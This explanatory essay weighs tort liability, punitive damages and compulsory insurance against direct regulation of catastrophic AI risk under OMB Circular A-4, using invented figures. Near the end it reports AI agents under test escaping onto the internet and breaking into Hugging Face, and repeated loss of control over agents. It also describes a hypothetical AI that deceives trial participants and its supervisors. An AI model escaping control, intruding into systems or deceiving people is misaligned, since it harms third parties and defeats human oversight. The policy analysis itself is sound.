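# Tort Liability and Mandatory Insurance as Alternatives to Regulating Catastrophic AI Risk under OMB Circular A-4

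## How Circular A-4 treats liability and insurance

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules, on how US agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of a rule before issuing it. An agency following the guidance compares its rule with alternatives, including changes to liability law and requirements that businesses carry insurance. Both alternatives have supporters in the debate over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Such a model might cause, or help someone cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a long failure of the power grid. To address this risk, a government could tell developers which precautions to take. It could also make them liable for the damage, or require them to prove they can pay for it, and leave the precautions to them and their insurers.

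Tort law, which is mostly made by the states, lets injured people sue those who injured them. It has two main standards of liability. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Victims recover little under either standard when the defendant has no money, so lawmakers often also require financial assurance, which is proof that a firm can pay for harm it may cause. This proof can take the form of insurance, a bond, a guarantee or a reserve of funds.

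Circular A-4 governs regulatory analyses, in which an agency states the need for federal action, examines the alternatives, and evaluates the costs and benefits of its proposal and of the main alternatives. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 and the Circular together require agencies to write these analyses, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), a set of answers to common questions published by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews them. "Economically significant" rules require the fullest analysis. Graham, who ran OIRA when OMB issued the Circular in 2003, writes in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that these are generally rules with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more. OMB replaced the 2003 text in 2023 and brought it back in 2025, so the 2003 wording applies here.

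### An example with invented numbers

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the Circular's concepts. None is an estimate of the risk from any real company.

| Input (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| The developer's reachable assets | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe under present law | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $1 trillion |
| Yearly cost of a safety measure the developer has not adopted | $200 million |
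| Effect of the measure | Halves the yearly chance |

Reachable assets are what victims could collect after other creditors have taken their share and after any fall in the firm's value. They may be much less than the firm's market price the day before the accident. The 2003 text reports that most estimates of the value of preventing one death lie between about $1 million and $10 million. At the top of that range, the trillion dollars corresponds to 100,000 deaths with no other damage.

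Expected harm, the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, is $1 billion a year. Halving the chance is therefore worth $500 million a year and costs $200 million a year, so the measure appears worthwhile for society. It may not be worthwhile for the developer, because a firm that can lose at most $100 billion has reason to treat the harm as a tenth of its true size. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

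### Where liability and insurance come in

Liability first becomes relevant in the statement of need, where OMB tells agencies to consider other remedies before they turn to federal regulation, even if a market has plainly failed. Its examples are antitrust enforcement, "consumer-initiated litigation in the product liability system" and administrative compensation systems. An administrative compensation system is a public scheme that pays injured people without an ordinary lawsuit. The federal vaccine-injury programme, for example, pays them from a tax on each dose.

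The word "consumer-initiated" fits an AI catastrophe poorly. Consumers who learn that a product is dangerous can pay less for it or buy something else, so their lawsuits reinforce pressure that the market already puts on the seller. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help may never have used the model or heard of the company, and so would have had no purchase to withhold. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that one party's actions impose on another without compensation. OMB accepts externalities as a ground for federal rules.

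Bystanders can and do sue over defective products in American courts, and the Circular's phrase is an example of a remedy, with no legal effect on who may sue. But an agency that relied on this passage to conclude that litigation makes a federal rule unnecessary would need evidence from outside the passage that suits by strangers after a catastrophe would discipline developers about as well as suits by customers discipline ladder makers.

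Liability and insurance appear again in the second part of the analysis, where the basis for considering them is stronger. Once an agency has decided that federal action is right, OMB wants it to explore "market-oriented approaches" as well as direct controls. These include fees, penalties, subsidies, tradable permits, changes in liability or property rights, and "required bonds, insurance or warranties". OMB notes that changes in liability include policies that alter the incentives of insurers and the people they insure. The passage is not limited to consumers. A federal statute making frontier developers strictly liable to anyone their models injure would be a change in liability, and a rule requiring developers to carry a certain amount of coverage before releasing a frontier model would be required insurance.

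The two passages also differ in the law they cover. Under the first, the agency considers whether the courts as they are make a rule unnecessary, while under the second it considers whether changing the law would work better than a rule. An argument that existing negligence law already restrains developers is relevant to whether a rule is needed, but not to the merits of strict liability, which an agency would have to compare separately.

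An agency may not analyze every listed alternative thoroughly, because the Circular lets it decide how many to consider and drop some after a preliminary look. Liability is at a further disadvantage because no agency can enact it alone. State courts and legislatures make most tort law, Congress can override them, and a federal regulator has no general power to make state judges apply strict liability. An agency might be tempted to note this in one sentence and analyze liability no further.

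Under Circular A-4, if the law keeps an agency from choosing the action that best satisfies the principles of Executive Order 12866, the agency should identify the legal constraint and estimate its opportunity cost, meaning the net benefit the public forgoes because of it. For example, if the barred option would yield $50 million a year more in net benefits than the best lawful one, that difference is the opportunity cost. OMB's stated reason is that Congress may find the information useful under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which requires OMB to report to Congress on the costs and benefits of federal rules. An agency's analysis of liability reform would therefore be written, in effect, for Congress. The instruction is somewhat circular, since an agency cannot know that the law bars its best option until it has made at least a rough comparison, but this is a reason to make that comparison.

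Mandatory insurance is an option that an agency may be able to adopt as well as describe. Where Congress has given an agency power to license an activity or set conditions on it, the statute may be broad enough to let the agency require proof of insurance. But the agency still cannot create the liability that the policy would cover. An insurer that promises to pay whatever the developer legally owes pays nothing if the developer owes nothing, so a mandate would have all the same gaps as the underlying tort law.

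### What goes into the totals

An agency measures every cost and benefit against a baseline, its best estimate of the world without the proposed rule. OMB wants the estimate to account for how the market will develop, other regulations and how well firms comply with them. The baseline should also include existing tort law and the precautions it already induces, state statutes, voluntary commitments and any insurance that developers already buy. In the invented example, the developer has not adopted the safety measure under today's law. If fear of lawsuits had already led it to do so, the baseline chance would be 1 in 2,000, and a federal rule requiring the same measure would add no safety benefit and almost no cost. An analysis can go wrong by ignoring the costs of tort liability, as critics of regulation may do, or by crediting a rule with care that firms would have taken anyway, as its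 defenders may.

The baseline may itself be uncertain. For example, it may be unclear whether courts would hold a developer to negligence or strict liability, or whether they would hold it liable at all for what a criminal did with its model. Under the Circular, analysts should measure against more than one baseline when the choice would change the result significantly, as it very probably would for frontier AI.

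The treatment of liability and insurance depends mainly on the concept of a transfer, a payment that moves money from one party to another without using up resources. OMB gives insurance payments as an example, and it tells agencies to leave transfers out of the totals and discuss them separately, under the rule's effects on the distribution of income. In the earlier example, the developer pays its $100 billion to the victims after the catastrophe. The payment makes the victims $100 billion better off and the developer's owners and creditors $100 billion worse off, so society's loss is still $1 trillion.

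Insurance premiums are also transfers to the extent that they cover expected claims. To cover a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of claims of up to $100 billion, an insurer has to collect $100 million a year on average, which is a transfer from the insured to eventual claimants. The insurer will charge more than this to cover administration, capital, uncertainty and profit. This excess, called the premium loading, is a real cost to the extent that it pays for labor and for capital that has other uses. OMB's 1996 guidance, which the Circular refined, works through a similar case in which a workplace-safety rule lowers employers' premiums. The agency should count the injuries avoided and any savings in administering the insurance, but not the fall in premiums that merely matches the fall in claims.

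Compensation therefore adds nothing to the net benefits of liability or insurance, which come only from changing what developers do. Many people will find this odd, because compensating the injured is a main purpose of tort law. The objection is also economic, because someone with a small chance of losing everything would usually pay more than the expected loss to be rid of the risk, so a reliable promise of compensation is worth something to that person even if no accident ever happens. Under the 2003 text, agencies should generally assume that society is risk-neutral, so that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion, but they may assume otherwise if they explain why. An agency could therefore count victims' relief from risk as a benefit of insurance, but it would have to justify doing so.

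Some critics doubt that the method suits such payments at all. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, an essay discussed by Speck (2026), Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis OIRA requires gives no useful guidance for a large class of tax and transfer rules. Their argument concerns taxes and public benefits, and it applies only partly to liability. A tort regime that only compensated victims would look almost worthless under the Circular, and the analysis would tell Congress little about whether to adopt it. But a regime that makes developers more careful also has ordinary effects, which the method can assess if they can be measured.

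OMB tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report any foreign effects separately. The example treats the whole $1 trillion in harm as domestic. If half the harm fell abroad, the main tables would show $500 billion, and the safety measure would be worth $250 million a year there, barely more than its cost. Unlike domestic payments, money that leaves the United States counts as a cost, and money that comes in counts as a benefit. Premiums paid to a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) in Zurich or Bermuda would be costs to the country, and the reinsurer's payout after a catastrophe would be a benefit. Compensation to foreign victims would also be a cost, though their injuries would not appear in the same table. An agency applying these instructions mechanically could find that a liability law looks worse the more fully it compensates people overseas.

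### When nobody knows the probability

None of this arithmetic is possible without a chance of catastrophe, and for frontier AI nobody has a chance that commands wide agreement. For benefits that an agency cannot quantify, the Circular recommends a threshold or break-even analysis: a calculation of how large the unknown quantity must be for the rule to have zero net benefit. Agencies can turn the same calculation on an unknown probability. If *p* is the yearly chance of catastrophe without the measure, the example breaks even where

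0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion = $200 million,

which gives *p* = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Someone who believes the chance is higher than that should favour the measure, and someone who believes it is lower should not. One can also fix the chance at 1 in 1,000 and ask how effective the measure must be, in which case the answer is a reduction of 20 percent. Put generally, the measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance by more than 1 in 5,000, whatever the starting point.

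Break-even analysis doesn't require an estimate of the exact chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can give. The analyst must still judge whether that chance is above or below the break-even point, which is hard, and the calculation provides no evidence either way. For liability and insurance, the analyst must also estimate how likely the developer is to respond, because a liability law only gives the developer a motive to adopt a safety measure, whereas a rule that the agency enforces ensures its adoption. A break-even analysis of liability must therefore include how strong the response would have to be to justify the cost of the lawsuits.

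For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, the Circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The agency should estimate a probability distribution for costs and benefits and report its mean and median, along with ranges or other useful features. If data are insufficient, the agency may use structured expert judgment. It may not base its analysis on a worst case, because a worst case by itself is not enough to calculate expected net benefits.

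It is unclear whether an AI rule would reach the billion-dollar threshold. In the example, halving a chance of 1 in 1,000 yields $500 million a year, which is below the threshold, while halving a chance of 1 in 500 yields exactly $1 billion. Whether an agency must formally analyse the uncertainty thus depends on the uncertain probability, and a cautious agency would do the analysis in either case.

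A formal analysis does not resolve disagreement among experts either. Suppose an agency gives equal weight to two groups of experts, one of which puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. Under the first estimate, the safety measure is worth $50 million a year, which is less than it costs. Under the second, it is worth $5 billion. The average chance is about 1 in 200, which makes the measure worth about $2.5 billion. The higher estimate largely determines this result, as it should in an expected-value calculation. But a reader who saw only the average would not learn that half the experts gave an estimate under which the measure costs more than it is worth, which is presumably why OMB asks for the spread as well.

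### Which edition is in force

The 2003 Circular A-4 had guided agencies for twenty years when OMB proposed revisions in April 2023 (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). OMB issued the final version that November and declared in the Federal Register notice that the 2003 Circular was superseded and rescinded (OMB 2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025.

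On 31 January 2025, Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14192*, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 with all its appendices and reinstate the text of 17 September 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15 of 12 February 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes no later one on Circular A-4. In April 2025, OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored the 1992 version of that circular, from which the 2003 text of A-4 takes one of its discount rates. Agencies have acted on the change. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, links the executive order to the discount rate that the Environmental Protection Agency now tells its staff to use.

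A discount rate converts future dollars into present ones. Under the 2003 edition, agencies use both 3 and 7 percent a year. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 edition dropped the 7 percent rate and set a default of 2 percent, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for the distant future. The choice of rate hardly matters in the invented example, because each year's spending buys safety in that same year. It has a large effect when money is spent now to reduce a later danger. Preventing a loss of $1 trillion thirty years away is worth about $131 billion today at 7 percent, $412 billion at 3 percent and $552 billion at 2 percent.

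The 2003 and 2023 editions also differ on whose gains and losses count and how much weight they get. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists among the 2023 changes new guidance on distributional analysis and an explanation of when agencies can consider global effects. The 2023 edition let agencies give a dollar more weight when it went to a poorer person, so a payment from a wealthy developer's shareholders to poorer victims could have counted as a net benefit. It also gave agencies more room to account for risk aversion. Both changes would have favored liability and insurance, because the 2003 edition leaves the compensation they provide out of total benefits and costs. With the return to the 2003 edition, their estimated net benefits depend almost entirely on deterrence.

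Besides changing which edition of Circular A-4 applies, Executive Order 14192 limits the costs of new regulation. An agency that proposes a new regulation must now identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and, as far as the law permits, offset the new costs by eliminating existing ones. For later fiscal years, OMB's director sets each agency an allowance for total incremental cost. Large net benefits do not by themselves exempt a rule from these limits. An agency that required the safety measure in the example would have to find $200 million a year in savings elsewhere, even though the measure is worth $500 million.

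The order defines a regulation as an agency's statement, so it would cover an insurance mandate that an agency imposed by rule but not a liability statute passed by Congress. It makes exceptions for regulations connected with national or homeland security and for any that the director exempts, and an agency might well argue that a rule on catastrophic AI risk qualifies. If that argument failed, liability reform would have an advantage over both the safety rule and the insurance mandate for reasons unrelated to its costs and benefits.

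## The case for relying on tort liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, makes the fullest argument for using tort law as the main answer to catastrophic AI risk. He begins with the externality described above, for which the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability does this directly, whereas a regulator has to guess which precautions a firm would take if it bore the full cost.

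Weil compares AI risk with climate change. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists have a fair idea of the damage from one more ton, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil thinks nobody can measure the danger of a new model well enough to tax it, but investigators could probably trace much of the harm back to the model and the company behind it. It therefore makes sense to make the company pay after the harm occurs.

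In their comments on a California study of frontier models, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) apply this to a government that does not know how large the risk is. A safety rule costs the developer in the example $200 million every year whether or not the danger exists, so passing one requires broad agreement that the danger is real. The cost of liability depends on the harm that happens or that developers expect. So someone who thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible should expect a liability law to cost developers little, and could support it alongside someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely. Courts also decide after the event, with evidence that no regulator had beforehand.

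Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems best. Suppose its engineers found a different measure that halved the chance of catastrophe for $50 million a year. A rule that required the $200 million measure would give the firm no reason to switch, but a firm that expected to pay for the harm would switch. Weil adds that the rules most likely to pass a cost-benefit test are ones a fully liable developer would probably follow anyway.

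The argument is for strict liability in particular. Under negligence, a developer that follows well-established safety practices avoids liability, but Weil worries that no established practice makes a very capable system safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. He also thinks it is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Some object that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that a government that wants more of AI's public benefits should subsidize them openly. Weil and Arnold would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, but not when the victim is a third party who never agreed to the contract.

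Geistfeld (2026), who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for enterprises could hurt the people it should protect because of its effect on the cost of insuring against injury. This objection seems stronger for customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through its prices, than for bystanders.

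Another weakness of liability is that the incentive it creates depends on how likely the developer thinks harm is. A developer that honestly believed the chance was 1 in 100,000 would do very little to prevent it. Weil proposes requiring insurance so that a more cautious party, the insurer, also has to judge the risk.

### What a victim must prove today

Existing law is much weaker than the regime Weil wants. In the earlier example of a criminal who starts an epidemic with a model's help, a victim suing the developer for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the illness, that the connection was close enough for the law to recognize, and that the illness did actual damage.

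One common test of reasonable care resembles the Circular's arithmetic. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated a party as negligent if it left out a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The safety measure in the example costs less than the harm it prevents, so a developer that left it out would fail Hand's test. But the victim has to identify the missing precaution and persuade a jury of the probabilities. In his summary of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main ways current law falls short. Most states also deny recovery in negligence for purely financial loss, so businesses that lost only income in a long power failure might recover nothing from a careless developer.

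A victim can also bring a product liability claim for a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn. For design claims, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design was available. All of these claims require a product, and courts have not settled whether software is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Product liability also fits poorly when a model does damage during internal testing, before the developer has sold it to anyone.

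Causation may be the hardest part. The developer can argue that the criminal would have found the same information in a library or from a rival's model, and the records that could settle the question may be gone. Even if the model made the difference, a deliberate crime by someone else has traditionally been a strong defense. That defense fails when the risk of such a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. Developers' published safety policies could help victims here, because several name biological weapons as a misuse to guard against. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of a model Meta had released openly. He does not think a developer could be held liable for publishing research that sped up its rivals and made them careless.

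When a model acts by itself, the defendant has no criminal to blame. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a California law signed in 2025 also prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Victims there must still prove the rest of their case.

Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, those that are uncommon and carry large risks even when people do them carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite as an example and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same class. Victims would then still have to prove causation, but not carelessness.

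### Charging the catastrophe to smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In the example, victims could not collect $900 billion of their loss, so the developer can ignore an expected loss of $0.9 billion a year.

His solution is to collect that money early through punitive damages, which courts award on top of the victim's loss to punish or deter. When a model causes an accident that the developer can pay for, and that suggests something far worse could have happened, the court would add a charge for the catastrophe that did not occur. Suppose the developer in the example also has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident of this kind. For the expected charge to equal $0.9 billion a year, courts would have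 to award $90 billion in punitive damages for each accident. The table shows the developer's expected payments if the safety measure halves the chance of both events.

| Expected yearly payment (invented figures) | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collectable part of the catastrophe | $100 million | $50 million |
| Compensation for the smaller accident | $10 million | $5 million |
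| Punitive damages for the smaller accident | $900 million | $450 million |
| Total | $1,010 million | $505 million |

The measure saves the developer $505 million a year. It saves society the same amount, $500 million from the catastrophe and $5 million from the smaller accident, so the developer's incentive to spend the $200 million matches the benefit to society. If the developer owed only compensatory damages, it would save only $55 million and would not adopt the measure. Under Circular A-4, the punitive damages are transfers, so the scheme's net benefit is the $505 million safety gain minus the $200 million cost of the measure, or $305 million, less the cost of the lawsuits.

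Weil sets out the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages due to one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA),

where N is the expected harm too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer could have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely this plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, the elasticity EP is 1, and if they cut the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. EA is the average across all the injuries. In the example N is $0.9 billion, CP is $1 billion and CT is $10 million, which gives $90 billion with a single kind of accident.

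Weil's best-known illustration does not quite follow this rule. An AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. The developer's expected punitive damages equal the full $2 billion only if the accident and the lawsuit were certain to happen. If the deception had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a judgment, they were $200 million. The same method applied to the shared example would add only $0.9 billion to each accident, an expected $9 million a year, or a hundredth of what is needed. Weil's stated aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly what they expect to cost others, which requires the $90 billion award, or a larger one if some victims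 never sue.

### Whether the same precautions prevent both

The scheme depends on a link between small accidents and large ones. The link is plausible in the clinical trial, because a system that deceives its supervisors to recruit patients might also deceive them about something worse, and training that stopped the deception would reduce both dangers. The link is less obvious for an engineered epidemic, because a filter that stops a model from giving bad medical advice may do nothing to stop it from helping a skilled criminal.

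In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might work hard to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. His formula is meant to prevent this. If a cosmetic fix halved the chance of the $1 billion accident but left the catastrophe as likely as before, the punitive damages for each accident would double to $180 billion, and the developer would save only the $5 million in compensation.

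But the developer in the example has only $100 billion and cannot pay $180 billion, so the cosmetic fix would cut its expected payments for the smaller accident from $910 million to $500 million a year. The fix would be worth $410 million a year to the firm and $5 million to society. Even without it, the $90 billion award plus $1 billion in compensation would take nearly everything the firm has. If the chance of the smaller accident were below about 1 in 110 a year, the necessary award would exceed the firm's assets. The proposal therefore reduces but does not remove the judgment-proof problem, and it works best when the warning accidents are fairly common.

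An AI catastrophe may occur without any warning accidents beforehand. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method fails for dangers that give no warning, but elsewhere he says he sees no strong reason to expect warning accidents to be absent. He offers little evidence either way, so an agency would have to treat their frequency as another unknown.

The punitive damages also require a forecast, which liability was supposed to avoid. A court can set ordinary compensation by looking at the damage, but to set N, a jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. With the two expert estimates used earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the award for the accident in the example would be $9 billion or $900 billion. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier and with less information. He hopes that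 tests of a model's abilities and tendencies could supply a lower bound. His reply has force, but his own rule limits it. The jury must use the estimate that a reasonable developer would have made before release, and may not raise it merely because the accident happened.

### Whether courts would award ninety times the loss

Punitive damages today generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks most plaintiffs in AI cases could not prove. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The Supreme Court's due process limits on punitive damages would still apply.

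In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose compensation was $1 million. It declined to set a fixed maximum but wrote that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. It added that punitive damages equal to compensation may be the most due process allows when compensation is already substantial, as a billion dollars would be.

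Under these limits, the scheme in the example would not give the developer a financial reason to adopt the safety measure. With punitive damages of nine times the loss, the measure would save the developer $100 million a year, half of what it costs. With damages equal to the loss, it would save $60 million. The award would have to reach $29 billion, or 29 times the loss, before the measure saved as much as it costs.

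*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be the greater obstacle. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, although it may consider those injuries in judging how blameworthy the conduct was. Courts can also consider potential harm, but the Court said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $90 billion would represent potential harm to other people. A defender of Weil's scheme could answer that the award charges the developer for a risk it created and does not punish it for past injuries to strangers, but no Supreme Court decision accepts that distinction.

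Courts have occasionally let very large multiples stand. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The $79.5 million award in *Williams*, about 97 times the compensation, also survived after Oregon's highest court upheld it again on a procedural ground. Neither case involved compensation close to $1 billion. A statute that gave developers clear notice of what they might owe would make a large award more likely to survive, but an agency should not assume that a court would enforce it in full. Congress could instead make the charge a penalty payable to the government. That penalty would resemble the risk tax that Weil considers impractical, except that a smaller accident would trigger it.

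### The claims that followed the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Weil uses the same term for the accidents his scheme relies on. Because the agents belonged to OpenAI and no outside criminal directed them, the case avoids some of the hardest questions of causation.

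Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for work on defenses, as Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. In a CNN interview that iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire to fight a long legal battle against the largest developers. News reports up to 23 November 2026 show no damages suit by any organization that the agents broke into, and no settlement.

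Others did go to court. On 29 September the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law. The group claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff time to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Florida's attorney general cited the intrusions that week when he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

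California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is the only one of these that involves large sums, and it too seeks no compensation for victims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, and the profits could be worth far more. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that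 the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had found.

None of this resembles the mechanism Weil describes. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and the suits mainly ask judges to order changes in how developers test their models. A judge who granted such an order would be choosing precautions, much as a regulator does. The best-placed plaintiff preferred to negotiate with a far larger company in its own industry, so even a clear warning accident may not lead to a damages award that a court could increase to account for the risk of catastrophe.

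Fear of liability may still have influenced OpenAI, which strengthened its safeguards and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before California sued. But the company was also facing bad publicity and calls for federal regulation, so an agency setting its baseline could not tell from this episode how much of the extra care to attribute to tort law.

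## The case for compulsory insurance and shared liability

Some writers argue that liability can deter a catastrophe only if someone is able to pay the damages. Weil would charge a judgment-proof developer early, while three other proposals would bring in an insurer, the federal government or the developer's competitors to pay. All three still need a law that makes developers liable, and Weil and Arnold warned the California study group that insurance without liability probably would not work.

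### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes liability rules for AI based on those for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", and the law would require them to insure against that liability.

"Strict" has its usual meaning, except that the developer loses most defenses based on the victim's conduct. The developer could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

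"Exclusive" means that only the developer is liable to injured outsiders. Suppose a power company lets a model manage its grid, the model runs on a cloud provider's computers, and it causes a regional blackout. Ordinarily, victims could try to sue the developer, the power company and the cloud provider. Each company would want its own policy, and insurers would have to set aside capital several times over for one accident. If only the developer is liable, one policy is enough, so Trout expects fewer lawsuits, lower premiums and more coverage from the same capital.

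The drawback is that the power company has less reason to be careful. Trout relies on studies of smaller AI accidents, which tend to find that the developer can prevent harm most cheaply and that the operator's influence shrinks as models become more autonomous. This is plausible for a flaw that arose in training, but only the power company can decide whether to let a model operate its switches at all.

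"Limited" means the law caps what the developer owes. Trout does not set an exact cap, but he thinks one much above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less work rather than take more care. Without a cap, he says, premiums would be prohibitive, and the public would then lose some of AI's benefits.

Trout argues that a liability cap is an improvement if it is well above the firm's assets and backed by compulsory insurance. A cap seems to remove any reason to prevent losses above it, but Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays. In the invented example, the cap is $200 billion, the developer must insure all of it, and expected claims are $200 million a year. If the premium tracks the risk, the safety measure lowers it by $100 million a year, twice what the measure would save an uninsured developer with $100 billion in assets.

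That is half of what the measure costs. The cap would have to be $400 billion for the fall in expected claims to match the $200 million cost, so a cap above $200 billion would lead the developer to take more care. Premium loading could also close the gap. If the insurer charged twice the expected claims because the risk was so uncertain, the measure would save the developer $200 million in premiums even under the $200 billion cap.

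Trout's reply does not cover measures that affect only the size of a disaster. Better containment that held the loss to $300 billion instead of $1 trillion would be worth $700 million a year to society, but the developer and its insurer would gain nothing from it, because the claims would reach the cap either way.

Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. The developers that get furthest may be those that most underestimate the danger, a version of the winner's curse. Insurance makes them pay a premium for that danger, $200 million a year in the example, whatever they believe about it. A mandate also prevents adverse selection, in which mainly the riskiest firms buy cover and premiums rise for everyone.

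The insurer now has the most reason to watch the developer, since it pays every claim up to the cap. Trout expects insurers to pool their capital for a risk this large, which would let them pay for safety research without helping a competitor. To keep such a monopoly from overcharging, he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. But if the insurer cannot tell whether a developer has adopted the safety measure, adopting it will not lower the developer's premium, and insurance would then be worse for safety than liability alone. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurance can make firms less careful and recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks that bars "pure captives", insurers that cover only the firm that owns them.

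Finding $200 billion of cover may be impossible. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think businesses using AI agents could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For the worst risks, they suggest a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability laws and a government backstop. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the market he describes.

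### Deciding which accidents count

A Critical AI Occurrence is an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the details open but suggests that the criteria might include the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) and whether the event hit critical infrastructure.

The definition determines whom victims can sue. If the blackout qualifies as critical, they can sue only the developer, and only up to the cap; otherwise they can also sue the power company under ordinary law. The power company would argue that the event was critical, and victims would argue that it was not if they thought the company could pay more than the developer's policy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns of disputes over which AI incidents qualify for insurance and how much cover each level of severity should have.

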